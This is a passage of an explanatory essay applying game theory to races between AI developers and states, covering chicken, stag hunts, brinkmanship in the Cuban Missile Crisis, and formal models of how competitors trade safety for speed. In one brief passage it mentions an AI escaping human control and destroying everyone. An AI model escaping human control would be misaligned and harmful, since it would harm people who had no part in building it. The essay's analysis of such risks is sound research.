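*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds the two questions into a formal model. Two states compete for superintelligence, and one may be ahead. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth somewhere between 0 and 1, depending on how much the winner takes. Catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be greater than 1. If a state that races gets there first, the chance of catastrophe is 15%, a figure based on surveys of AI experts. A state that pauses puts safety first and progresses more slowly, but it can still win.

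Roussel and colleagues calculate how high C, the harm from catastrophe relative to the value of winning, must be for each state to pause against a pausing rival and against a racing one. Suppose that the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and small differences in capability matter a lot. The model's payoffs then imply that a state will pause alongside a pausing rival if C is above about 1.6, but will pause against a racing rival only if C is above about 8.9. Both states therefore race when C is below the first threshold and pause when it is above the second. In between, each state pauses only if the other does, so the game is a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust.

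Chicken can't occur in this example because it would require C to be both below 1.6 and above 8.9. These conditions conflict because a second racer adds little danger. A state that races alone wins about 82% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is about 12%. When both states race, the chance is 15%, far less than double.

The model does produce one result that looks like chicken to someone who sees only the states' behaviour. If one state is far enough ahead, it may pause, since it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway. The other state races because that is its only hope of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this world Subversion. The leader holds back because it prefers to pause whether or not the other state races, not because it has the weaker nerve. Threats would gain the laggard nothing beyond what it already gets by being behind.

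### People can race when racing doesn't pay

All these models derive behaviour from payoffs. Many people do the reverse and infer from companies' racing that racing must be in their interest. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that this doesn't follow, because many people can be building AI very fast even if that isn't the best selfish choice. She asks readers to imagine chess champions playing fiercely against each other at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but their strategy is a mistake because the event isn't a chess tournament.

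Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify moving fast despite great harm to others, and to justify giving up on persuading rivals to slow down, on the grounds that the rivals' incentives make persuasion futile. Both justifications assume that the competitors really have the incentives of a race. If they have misjudged their own interests, or are in a stag hunt and merely distrust each other, they may be quite open to persuasion.

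Her other image is of cities each dragging a huge wooden horse through their gates, afraid that an enemy will get one first. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. She asks whether seeing other cities do this would be enough to make you want the biggest horse in your own square.

The soldiers in a Trojan horse mainly threaten the city that lets them in, so a city that left its horse outside would avoid the danger even if every other city opened its gates. An AI that escaped human control might also harm people who had no part in building it, and in the August post it destroys everyone. In that case, a developer whose rivals are racing gains no safety by pausing alone. The Trojan horse image separates behaviour from incentives well, but it makes pausing alone look safer than it would be if the danger were shared.

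The race between AI developers could be a prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, a stag hunt between competitors who don't trust each other, or a mistake. It could also be chicken, if each side is waiting for the other to give way. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Grace has argued for years that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, and Zvi Mowshowitz has made the same point in his AI newsletter.

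### What two players and one move leave out

In the simplest models, each side chooses once and can't see the other's choice in time to respond. Real competitors can watch each other and respond, so Abraham and colleagues also study a version with repeated rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round. Countries can agree to go at the baseline pace and to accelerate permanently if either cheats, a strategy game theorists call a "grim trigger".

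This can rescue cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the example with c = 1, keeping the agreement is worth 6, cheating is worth 7 if AGI arrives in that same round, and a joint race is worth 5. If the chance of AGI in any one round is 10%, cheating is worth 10% of 7 plus 90% of 5, which is 5.2. That is less than 6, so neither country cheats. If the chance is 60%, cheating is worth 6.2 and the agreement collapses. With these numbers the break-even point is 50%. (The calculation leaves out any profits that the countries make from AI before AGI arrives. Those can help or hurt, depending on which pace earns more.)

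A "round" here is the time it takes to notice that the other side has cheated. If that takes a year, and AGI might well arrive within the year, the threat of retaliation does little to deter cheating. A pause is therefore easier to sustain when AGI is still some way off or when cheating is easy to detect.

The same payoffs can also lead to very different races, depending on how much each firm trusts the other to be sensible. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a paper on races between firms that unfold over time. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria, much as in a stag hunt. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

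Competitors also have more than two choices. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends pauses in which a company stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes if its rivals don't follow. In a two-choice game, a company that pauses alone has lost, but a company that can resume has lost only some time. In the earlier stag hunt with a 10% risk, a competitor had to be 90% sure of its rival because pausing alone would leave it worse off by 0.9. If it could resume early enough to cut that loss to 0.1, it would need to be only 50% sure. In chicken, such a pause doesn't let the rival win, because if the rival keeps going, both will soon be racing again. Irving concedes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

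Some of the missing choices are hostile. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the single-round version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

The more competitors there are, the less any one of them can reduce the danger by pausing. If ten companies are racing and one stops, the danger may hardly change. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can happen when each firm expects others to build AGI anyway. Two competitors are playing chicken only if each believes that its own decision greatly affects the danger. The leading two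 or three companies might reasonably believe that, but the tenth probably wouldn't.

Countries and companies are not single players either. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years, which can reward decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. They also assume that the race ends when somebody wins, but a loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence, which would add a second risk of catastrophe. A joint race would then be more dangerous than their model allows. For the race to be a game of chicken, though, the danger would have to double, and a second independent risk of the same size would fall just short of that.

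## How can a competitor gain by being, or seeming, reckless?

A driver who can't swerve has an advantage in a game of chicken. If the other driver knows this, they have to choose between swerving, which loses 1, and crashing, which loses 10. A driver who badly wants to win therefore has a reason to give up control of the car, or at least to seem like they might.

### Throwing out the steering wheel

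Herman Kahn described in *On Escalation* how a skilful player might try to win at chicken. The player gets into the car drunk, wears very dark glasses and, once the car is going fast, throws the steering wheel out of the window. Kahn added that the player has a problem if the opponent isn't watching or tries the same thing.

Throwing out the steering wheel is a complete commitment, because it removes the option to yield. A driver who bets a friend a large sum that they won't swerve makes a weaker commitment, because they can still yield but would lose the money. Either way, the commitment works only if the other driver sees it, believes it, can still yield, and hasn't made the same commitment. Otherwise, the committed driver may have given up the only way to avoid a crash and gained nothing.

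The last condition is a particular problem because both drivers have the same reason to commit. Suppose each driver decides before the start whether to remove their steering wheel, without knowing the other's decision. If only one removes it, the other sees this and swerves, so the driver who committed gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both remove it, they crash and get −10 each. If neither does, they play the ordinary game, averaging −0.1 each if they choose at random as in the mixed equilibrium.

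These payoffs have the order T > R > S > P, so deciding whether to commit is itself a game of chicken. The formula for q gives 1.1/10.1, so each driver removes the wheel about 11% of the time. They crash in about 2% of games instead of 1%, counting the crashes that still happen when both keep their wheels, and their average payoff is about −0.2 instead of −0.1. Each driver would prefer to be the only one who could remove the wheel, but both are worse off when both can.

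### A little suspicion is enough

Seeming reckless can work even if the other driver isn't convinced. With the drivers' payoffs, swerving is better whenever the other driver is more than 10% likely to go straight. If you see a steering wheel fly out of the other car and think there is a 15% chance that it was the real one and not a spare, swerving is your better choice. The same is true if you think there is a 15% chance that the other driver is drunk or is a king of the ashes.

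The threshold is lower when a crash would be worse. It is 1% for a loss of 100 and 67% for a loss of only 1.5. A reputation for recklessness therefore works better the more seriously an opponent takes the danger.

This gives ordinary drivers a strong incentive to imitate reckless ones. If the other driver thinks there is a 15% chance that they are reckless, they can go straight every time and win every time, provided the other driver responds sensibly. Without having to like ruin at all, the imitator does as well as a real king of the ashes does against a rival who knows they are facing one.

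In a passage quoted in Isegoria's blog post *Nations have been known to bluff*, Thomas Schelling argues that a government with a duty to appear responsible can hardly keep seeming impetuous forever about its most important decisions. A company that sells to hospitals and banks may have the same difficulty.

The larger problem comes when both drivers cultivate a reputation for recklessness. If each suspects the other of being reckless, it is sensible for both to swerve. But each may instead rely on their own reputation to make the other swerve. Going straight is worthwhile for a driver who is more than 90% sure the other will swerve, and someone who has spent years looking dangerous may well feel that sure. If both feel that sure, they go straight and crash, although each would rather have lost than crashed.

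Imitation also weakens the signal. If half of all drivers wear very dark glasses, the glasses are poor evidence that a driver is reckless, and a driver who wants to frighten people has to do something more extreme.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A government can't easily convince a rival that it will start a nuclear war over one island, because carrying out the threat would be close to suicide. A chapter title in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition) describes his solution: "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". In this strategy, called brinkmanship, the government starts something that might lead to a war nobody wants, rather than threatening to start the war itself, and lets the risk continue until the other side gives way.

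Schelling later compared the two sides to climbers near the edge of a cliff. Neither can plausibly threaten to jump, but either can "credibly threaten to fall off accidentally by standing near the brink". *We haven’t got but one more day*, a study of the Cuban Missile Crisis by Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), quotes this passage and describes brinkmanship as a deliberate and controlled loss of control.

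A threat of a smaller risk is also less dangerous for the side that makes it. Suppose one driver announces, "If you don't swerve, I'll run a 20% risk of a crash, and if we survive that, I'll swerve myself." An opponent who doesn't swerve gets −10 with probability 20% and 1 with probability 80%, for an average of −1.2. Swerving gives −1, so an ordinary opponent swerves. Making the threat is better than simply swerving if the driver is at least 47% sure that it will work. For a threat of a certain crash, the driver would have to be at least 82% sure.

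Keeping the risk at 20% is difficult. The risk has to be high enough to make the opponent yield and low enough for the threatener to bear, and the method works only because neither side fully controls that risk.

### Thirteen days in October 1962

In mid-October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. On 22 October, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. In the same speech, he promised full retaliation against the Soviet Union if anyone launched a nuclear missile from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere. This promise was a commitment in the sense used here, because backing out of something so solemn and public would have been very damaging.

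Dixit and colleagues argue that a simple threat doesn't explain what happened next. On their reading, Kennedy was in effect telling Khrushchev that the blockade created a risk of war, that neither of them wanted war, and that Khrushchev could end the risk by withdrawing the missiles.

The risk was real because neither leader controlled everyone on his own side. On 27 October a local Soviet commander shot down an American spy plane after interpreting his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. That day the crew of a Soviet submarine also considered firing a nuclear torpedo. The crews of the American ships above didn't know the submarine carried one. During the crisis General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, had nuclear bombers fly past their usual turnaround points towards Soviet airspace without Kennedy's knowledge.

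Kennedy thought the chance of war was 20% on the day the blockade began, and his later estimate was higher. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, agreed with his immediate superiors that the chance was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. They reasoned that Khrushchev would have to back down because the United States had far more nuclear weapons. Ellsberg later decided that the higher estimates were right, because he hadn't known at the time how far the leaders were losing control of events.

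The crisis also shows how a player can weaken its bargaining position by seeming careful. On 26 October Khrushchev privately offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. He then asked for the removal of American missiles from Turkey as well. According to Dixit and colleagues, he seems to have been encouraged by the US Navy's gentle enforcement of the blockade and by a well-connected American columnist who had suggested the same swap in print.

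Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October. Kennedy had secretly offered to remove the missiles from Turkey as well, but Khrushchev appears to have decided to back down before he learned of the offer. This suggests that the danger influenced him more than the concession did. The Soviet leadership had resolved on 22 October not to let the crisis lead to war, though the Americans didn't know it. Kennedy also dreaded a war, so two ordinary players came close to a crash that neither wanted.

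Dixit and colleagues model this in thirteen steps, one for each day. On each day either player can concede. If neither does, there is some chance of catastrophe, which rises daily and reaches 100% on the last day. Each player knows how bad a catastrophe would be for itself but not for the other. Hardliners, who would find a catastrophe less bad than losing, never concede. The most frightened players concede first, so as the danger grows, a player whose opponent hasn't conceded learns that the opponent is tougher than average.

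This uncertainty makes crashes more common, as a one-day version with the drivers' payoffs shows. Suppose the harm from a crash differs from driver to driver and is spread evenly between 0 and 20, so the average is still 10. Only 5% of drivers would rather crash than lose, but in equilibrium 22% go straight, because everyone whose harm would be below about 4.5 finds it worth gambling that the other driver will yield. The drivers crash in 5% of games, compared with 1% when both know that the harm to each would be 10.

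Adding a milder first day makes a crash more likely. Suppose holding on through the first day carries a 10% risk of a crash if both drivers do it, and the survivors then play the one-day game. Now 65% of drivers hold on through the first day, since the risk is fairly small and the other driver might give up. The overall chance of a crash rises to about 7%, because a milder start can draw in people who would have stayed out of a more dangerous contest.

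### Two teams at 98% and 99%

In *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), people on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI safe, discussed whether AI developers could get into a similar contest. The discussion began with a comment that nuclear weapons are a poor analogy for AI accidents, because everyone can agree to avoid accidents and there is nothing like mutually assured destruction. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made the same argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from 6 August 2019, and mentioned having recently posted it on the forum.

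In reply, a commenter ranked three outcomes from worst to best: either side builds the technology incorrectly, the rival builds it successfully, or one's own side builds it successfully. The commenter added that "a sufficiently cynical actor" might consider the rival's success worse than a failure by either side, which would make that actor a king of the ashes.

The commenter compared the contest to a dollar auction, in which the highest bidder wins a dollar but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid. Someone about to lose with a bid of 90 cents would rather bid a dollar than pay 90 cents for nothing, and the bidding can easily go past a dollar. Similarly, each AI team might keep accepting a little more risk to get ahead, until both were going as fast as possible.

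In the reply's example, one team has raised its risk of catastrophe to 99% and its rival, slightly ahead, has raised its own to 98%. If the first team commits to stopping, the rival can finish the work at a risk of about 1%, and the first team's expected payoff is 0.99B + 0.01A. If the first team continues and finishes first, its expected payoff is 0.01C + 0.99A. With the drivers' payoffs for the three outcomes (C = 1, B = −1, A = −10), stopping is worth −1.09 and continuing is worth −9.89.

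The first commenter accepted that teams can de-escalate, unlike bidders in a dollar auction, but said this led to "something like a game of chicken", in which each team would want to force the other to de-escalate first.

Both commenters seem right to me, but about different levels of risk. Two evenly matched teams that race at a joint risk of r each get an average payoff of −10r, as in the earlier example of drivers who might survive a collision. Withdrawing is worth −1.09, so neither team gains by it until the joint risk passes about 11%. Above that level, each would rather withdraw than keep racing, but would prefer that the other withdraw, which is worth 0.89. So the argument for withdrawing explains why ordinary teams should never reach a 98% risk, but not why they would stop at 5%.

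It also assumes that the remaining team becomes careful. If the joint risk is 20%, a team that withdraws is better off only if its rival's risk then falls below about 11%. In an AI race, unlike the drivers' game, the side that stays in can still cause a catastrophe on its own, so a team that seems careless about the technology gives its rival little reason to yield. To win by seeming reckless, a developer has to convince its rival that it can't be stopped while both are racing but will probably slow down once the rival withdraws.

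Shah told AI Impacts that the analogy with nuclear war fails because a nuclear threat depends on being able to hurt the other side, while an AI catastrophe would hurt both. This is a good objection to comparing AI accidents with deterrence, but a weaker one to comparing them with brinkmanship, which relies on a risk that both sides share. Shah also argued that even if the United States and China believed the first to build AGI would win everything, extinction would still be worse than losing, so they would take significantly less risk. That is probably true of most people in charge, but the missile crisis showed that two sides can fear ruin and still run a high risk of it.

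### What could serve as a steering wheel in AI?

An AI company can't make itself physically unable to stop, but it can arrange to be penalized if it stops, and the penalty might not have to be very large. In the drivers' game, a driver would prefer a certain crash to swerving only if the penalty for swerving exceeded 9. If both drivers going straight carried only a 20% risk of a crash, P would be −2, and a penalty slightly above 1 would be enough.

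Huge spending in advance is the most visible way a company might commit itself to racing. Money already spent is gone whether the company races or pauses, so it shouldn't affect the choice. But if the company has loans it can repay only by staying in the lead, a pause could bankrupt it, and a rival that knows this has reason to expect it to keep going. The company may still be able to make a pause more affordable by renting out its computers or using them to run existing products.

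A public launch date is a weaker commitment. A company that misses one loses some credibility and perhaps some customers, but software companies often postpone launches. A company can also meet the date by releasing a less capable system. Promises to investors are harder to break, because investors can sue, sell their shares or replace the management. But investors can also agree to a delay, and they have good reason to if they become convinced of a danger that would harm them too. A rival can foresee this, so it may not take the promise very seriously.

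The timing also differs, because drivers in a game of chicken have to swerve within a few seconds, while AI companies make thousands of decisions over several years. Shah doubted that a developer could identify a discrete point at which it had won. If Shah is right, there may be no last moment to yield either, and a company can slow down slightly, watch its rivals and speed up again. Kennedy had a similar worry in 1962, because his speech set no deadline and the Soviet Union could stall.

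Outsiders can see a data centre, but they usually can't see which safety tests a company has skipped. Skipping tests in secret adds to the danger and may make the company faster, but it puts no pressure on a rival that doesn't know about it. It is like Kahn's driver throwing out the steering wheel while the opponent looks the other way. Everyone hears a public vow never to slow down, but it puts little pressure on rivals because it is so easy to make.

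Most of the commitments available to AI companies are therefore much easier to reverse than throwing out a steering wheel. That makes them less effective as threats, but also means that two companies can still back out after both have made them.

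## How much safety do competitors give up?

A driver in chicken can only swerve or go straight, but an AI developer can choose how much safety to give up. It can test a new system for six months or six days, and it can let the system do more or less without a person's approval. Several formal models treat safety as a scale instead of a choice between racing and pausing. In most of them, competitors respond to a reckless rival by becoming more reckless themselves, whereas a driver in chicken who expects the other to go straight will swerve.

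### The fastest team wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams, each trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers never finish, so their precautions don't affect the risk.

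A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it is indifferent between a rival's success and a disaster. A team with e above 1 would be a king of the ashes, but Armstrong and colleagues leave out this case. On this scale, the ordinary driver who rates winning at 1, losing at −1 and a crash at −10 has an enmity of about 0.18. The king who rates a crash at −0.5 instead has an enmity of about 1.33.

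In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams take the same level of precautions, s, and one considers lowering its level by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than letting an equally careful rival win, so the gain is εse/µ.
- If it wins, it is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n.

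In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore

1 − µ/(en),

or zero if µ is at least as large as en. The table shows the result when µ is 1, which means that dropping every precaution makes up for the largest possible difference in capability.

| Enmity | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (the ordinary driver) | 0% | 0% |
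| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 1.33 (the king of the ashes) | 63% | 85% |

The bottom row extends the formula beyond the range that the paper covers. The risk doesn't jump as enmity passes 1, the point beyond which a team prefers ruin to a rival's victory. Two teams that fall just short of that preference already have an even chance of disaster.

More teams make the race more dangerous. Cutting corners raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the added risk matters to the team only if it would have won anyway, which is less likely with more rivals. The danger falls as µ rises, because cutting corners then rarely changes who wins. At µ = 5, even five teams at maximum enmity would take every precaution.

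Knowing more about each other's capabilities can make teams less careful. If two teams at maximum enmity know both teams' capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that is only slightly ahead has to take less care to stay ahead.

### Who will promise to be careful?

The same payoffs give a team's best reply to its rival, although the paper doesn't calculate it. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, a team should choose precautions of about 0.82 if its rival takes complete precautions, 0.5 if the rival chooses 0.5, and 0.33 if the rival takes none. A team should take fewer precautions against a less careful rival because being careful makes it more likely to lose, and losing to a reckless rival probably means a disaster.

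Throwing out the steering wheel, which here means committing to take no precautions, would therefore be a mistake. The team would get nothing, because its own victory would be a disaster and it considers its rival's victory just as bad. If a team instead publicly committed to complete precautions, its rival would raise its own precautions to 0.82. Compared with the ordinary equilibrium, the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to 12%, and the committed team's average payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.33.

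The rival would gain even more, with a payoff of 0.54. If both teams committed, each would get 0.5. The four payoffs for a team deciding whether to commit are as follows.

| | Rival commits to complete precautions | Rival doesn't commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Team commits** | 0.5 (R) | 0.33 (S) |
| **Team doesn't commit** | 0.54 (T) | 0.25 (P) |

This is a game of chicken, because T > R > S > P. Each team would prefer that only the other be careful, but would rather be careful alone than have neither be careful. So a race in which one team's recklessness makes the other more reckless can still contain a game of chicken over who will promise to be safe. The game is fairly mild, since a team gains only 0.04 by leaving the promise to its rival. It also requires each team to be able to see whether the other is keeping its promise.

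### The most reckless competitor decides

In the race just described, a careless loser does no harm. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) instead assumes that every competitor ends up with a working technology and that any one of them can cause a catastrophe.

Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, for example how much an AI may do on its own. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some point they cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows in advance where that point is. The chance of a catastrophe therefore depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and the one with the stronger technology is more likely to win.

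A catastrophe is worth −1 to everyone, losing is worth 0, and winning is worth π, which can differ from player to player. A player with π = 0.1 breaks even on a gamble when winning is ten times as likely as catastrophe. No player in this model is a king of the ashes, because everyone prefers losing to a catastrophe.

Polborn illustrates the range of possible attitudes with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. When Compton learned in 1942 that a bomb might ignite the oceans, he thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. That position amounts to a π of zero and is almost the reverse of what Russell wrote in October 1945. But Compton later agreed to go ahead as long as the risk was below about three in a million.

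Polborn's main result is that in any equilibrium where nobody chooses at random, all players choose the same restrictions, even if they value the prize very differently.

1. Suppose one player has tighter restrictions than another. It can loosen them a little without adding to the danger, because the other player's technology is still the most dangerous, and its chance of winning goes up. It will therefore loosen them until it has caught up.
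2. Now suppose all the players have the same restrictions. Any player that loosens its own gains some chance of winning and adds to everyone's danger. The added danger is equally bad for all of them, but the gain is proportional to π. If the player with the highest π doesn't want to loosen its restrictions, nobody else does either.

The most eager player's preferences alone therefore determine which levels can last. In one of Polborn's examples, the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. In the less decisive form of the contest, two players who both have π = 0.01 can keep the risk down to 0.7%. If one of them has π = 0.1 instead, the lowest risk they can sustain is 6.7%, and the cautious player takes as many risks as the eager one.

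A single king of the ashes does much more damage in Polborn's model than in the drivers' game, where the ordinary driver swerves and nobody crashes. In Polborn's model, a cautious player gains no safety by yielding, so it matches its eager rival. The eager player gains no advantage, since both are then equally likely to win. If each of ten competitors has an independent 5% chance of being unusually reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 40%. The chance of at least two, the number needed for a crash in the drivers' game, is only 9%.

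Polborn's third main finding is that players are more reckless when a small advantage is more decisive, which is measured by a number called α. If one of two players has a technology that is 10% stronger, it wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% of the time when α is 30. For two players with π = 0.1, the lowest sustainable risk of catastrophe is 6.7% when α is 3 and 42% when α is 30. At the higher α, each player's average payoff is about −0.39, but both could have had almost 0.05 by staying safe.

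If α is high enough, the only equilibrium of this kind is for everyone to drop all restraint, however small the prize. A player who moves slightly ahead then wins almost everything while adding only slightly to the danger, so each player is willing to take one such step after another.

Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, even when α is low, because tightening one's own restrictions doesn't help if a rival has none. The players would all prefer the safest equilibrium, as in a stag hunt. Polborn notes that they would reach it if they moved one after another, but rivals who distrust each other and can't observe each other's restrictions could easily end up in a worse one.

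### Desperate laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that gradually come to understand a new technology, such as a military application of AI. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a greater risk of a disaster for both states. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

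A disaster is worth −1 to each side, winning is worth 0 and losing is worth −e, where e is enmity. Enmity is again less than 1, so both sides would rather lose than have a disaster.

The danger depends partly on whether the state that is behind is desperate enough to gamble. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys what it has now, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses anyway. Waiting is worth −e and gambling is worth −d − (1 − w − d)e, so the laggard gambles if

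e(w + d) > d.

With a 10% risk of disaster and a 40% chance of winning, a developer would gamble if its enmity, e, is above 0.2. If its chance of winning is 2%, e has to be above 0.83. A king of the ashes, with e above 1, would gamble however small its chance of winning.

Stafford and colleagues find that when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is reasonably effective, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up. The laggard can then match its earlier performance with a version it understands better, and it has some hope of reaching the safe level first. When enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance, catching up makes the race more dangerous because it gives a state that had been sitting out a reason to compete. If enmity is low enough, both sides wait until the technology is completely safe.

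They compare the laggard to a runner deciding whether to cheat. Runners who are level won't cheat if they are likely to be caught, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly too far back may see cheating as the only way to win. A leader that expects its rival to gamble may also deploy early, partly to end the race before the rival causes a disaster.

This differs from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which teams that know each other's capabilities are in most danger when they are nearly level. In that model the highest score always wins, so taking risks isn't worthwhile for a team far behind. In the states' race, a weaker technology sometimes succeeds. It is therefore unwise to assume that an AI race is safest when one side has a large lead, or when the two are nearly level, without knowing what the side that is behind could do with the technology it already has.

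Making the technology safer can also backfire. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead.

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Both deploy their most powerful version at every stage |
| About 17% to 20% | The laggard waits |
| Above about 20% | The leader waits too, and if they draw level they use weaker versions |

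Research that cut this risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Similarly, the drivers in chicken crashed less often when a crash was worse. But further improvements help once both sides are deploying everything they have, and Stafford and colleagues find that this point comes sooner when enmity is high.

When there is more than one equilibrium, these results are for the safest one, so real states could do worse. In the calculations, lower enmity never increases the danger, but helping the laggard or the leader could increase or reduce it.

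### More firms and more money

Safety also takes resources. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides a limited supply between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to end in doom. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

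Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it also makes AGI safer depends on the number of firms. If there are few enough that AGI has a positive expected value for the firms that build it, extra resources can make it safer. In a more crowded market, firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them, and extra resources make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety when there are few firms and improve it when there are many.

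In the model, firms also have a reason to show restraint. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, competitors should slow down if one company convincingly commits to caution, and all of them can end up better off. In chicken, a driver who is certain to swerve lets the other win, but here, as in the two-team calculation above, a commitment to safety makes the rival safer too. A cautious government project could have the same effect on private firms.

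*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies how much three rival labs slow down during the period when AI progresses from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, and slower progress leaves more time for safety research.

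In Gan's main example, the racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Requiring every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, without slowing the race, would cut the chance only to 54%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule.

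Gan takes the 75% figure and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so both are assumptions. In the model, the labs race for two reasons: each wants the prize for arriving early, and each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. Removing the competition for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule, or 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Its share is smaller if it is removed second, after the labs already take the danger to others into account. But Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The calculation therefore shows how strongly labs would have to care about being first to race that fast, but not whether they do care that much.

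### Near and distant prizes

Most of these models treat the race as one big decision, or reduce it to a constant pace. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) lets developers choose in every round whether to be safe or unsafe. Safe development costs money each round and moves at speed 1, while unsafe development is free and moves at a higher speed, s. Developers earn some profit in every round, and the first to complete a set number of rounds wins a large prize, which they share if they tie.

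A developer that is always unsafe has probability p of a disaster, which wipes out everything it has gained but leaves its rival unharmed. The developers belong to a population of 100 and tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best reply. Successful strategies therefore spread, much as they do in the hawk and dove game, where successful animals leave more offspring.

When the prize is near, it is worth far more than the profits along the way, so we can ignore those profits. Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Han and colleagues average payoffs over the rounds a race takes, so finishing faster also raises the prize's value per round. If a safe developer that wins alone gets 1, then T is 1.5(1 − p), R is 0.5, S is 0 and P is 0.75(1 − p).

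| Risk of disaster for an unsafe developer | T | R | S | P | Game | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | Deadlock | Unsafe development |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe development |
| 75% | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | Stag hunt | Unsafe development |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.075 | Stag hunt | Safe development |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here. But safe development spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between those values, all the developers would be better off safe, but copying successful developers leads them to be unsafe. When p is 75%, the unsafe strategy has a long-run share of 81%, and when p is 90%, it has essentially disappeared.

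The 75% case is odd because a developer facing a safe rival does better by being safe too. But a safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe one. Against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, safe developers get an average payoff of 0.25 and unsafe ones get 0.28, so unsafe behavior spreads.

Han and colleagues also include a conditional strategy that starts out safe and then copies what the rival did in the previous round. This resembles the threat of retaliation that could sustain an agreement between countries. The strategy doesn't help when the prize is near, because playing safe for even one round is enough to lose the race.

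When the prize is distant, it matters less than the profits in each round, and the conditional strategy works well because a developer that loses a little in the first round has plenty of time to respond. In two examples with a million rounds and the same 75% risk, the unsafe strategy has a share of 20% or less. When unsafe work is hard to detect, the conditional strategy does better than unconditional safety because developers who use it don't keep being exploited.

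The contrast between near and distant prizes suggests that telling everyone AGI is about to arrive could make developers less careful, even if the claim is false.

### Which conclusions survive?

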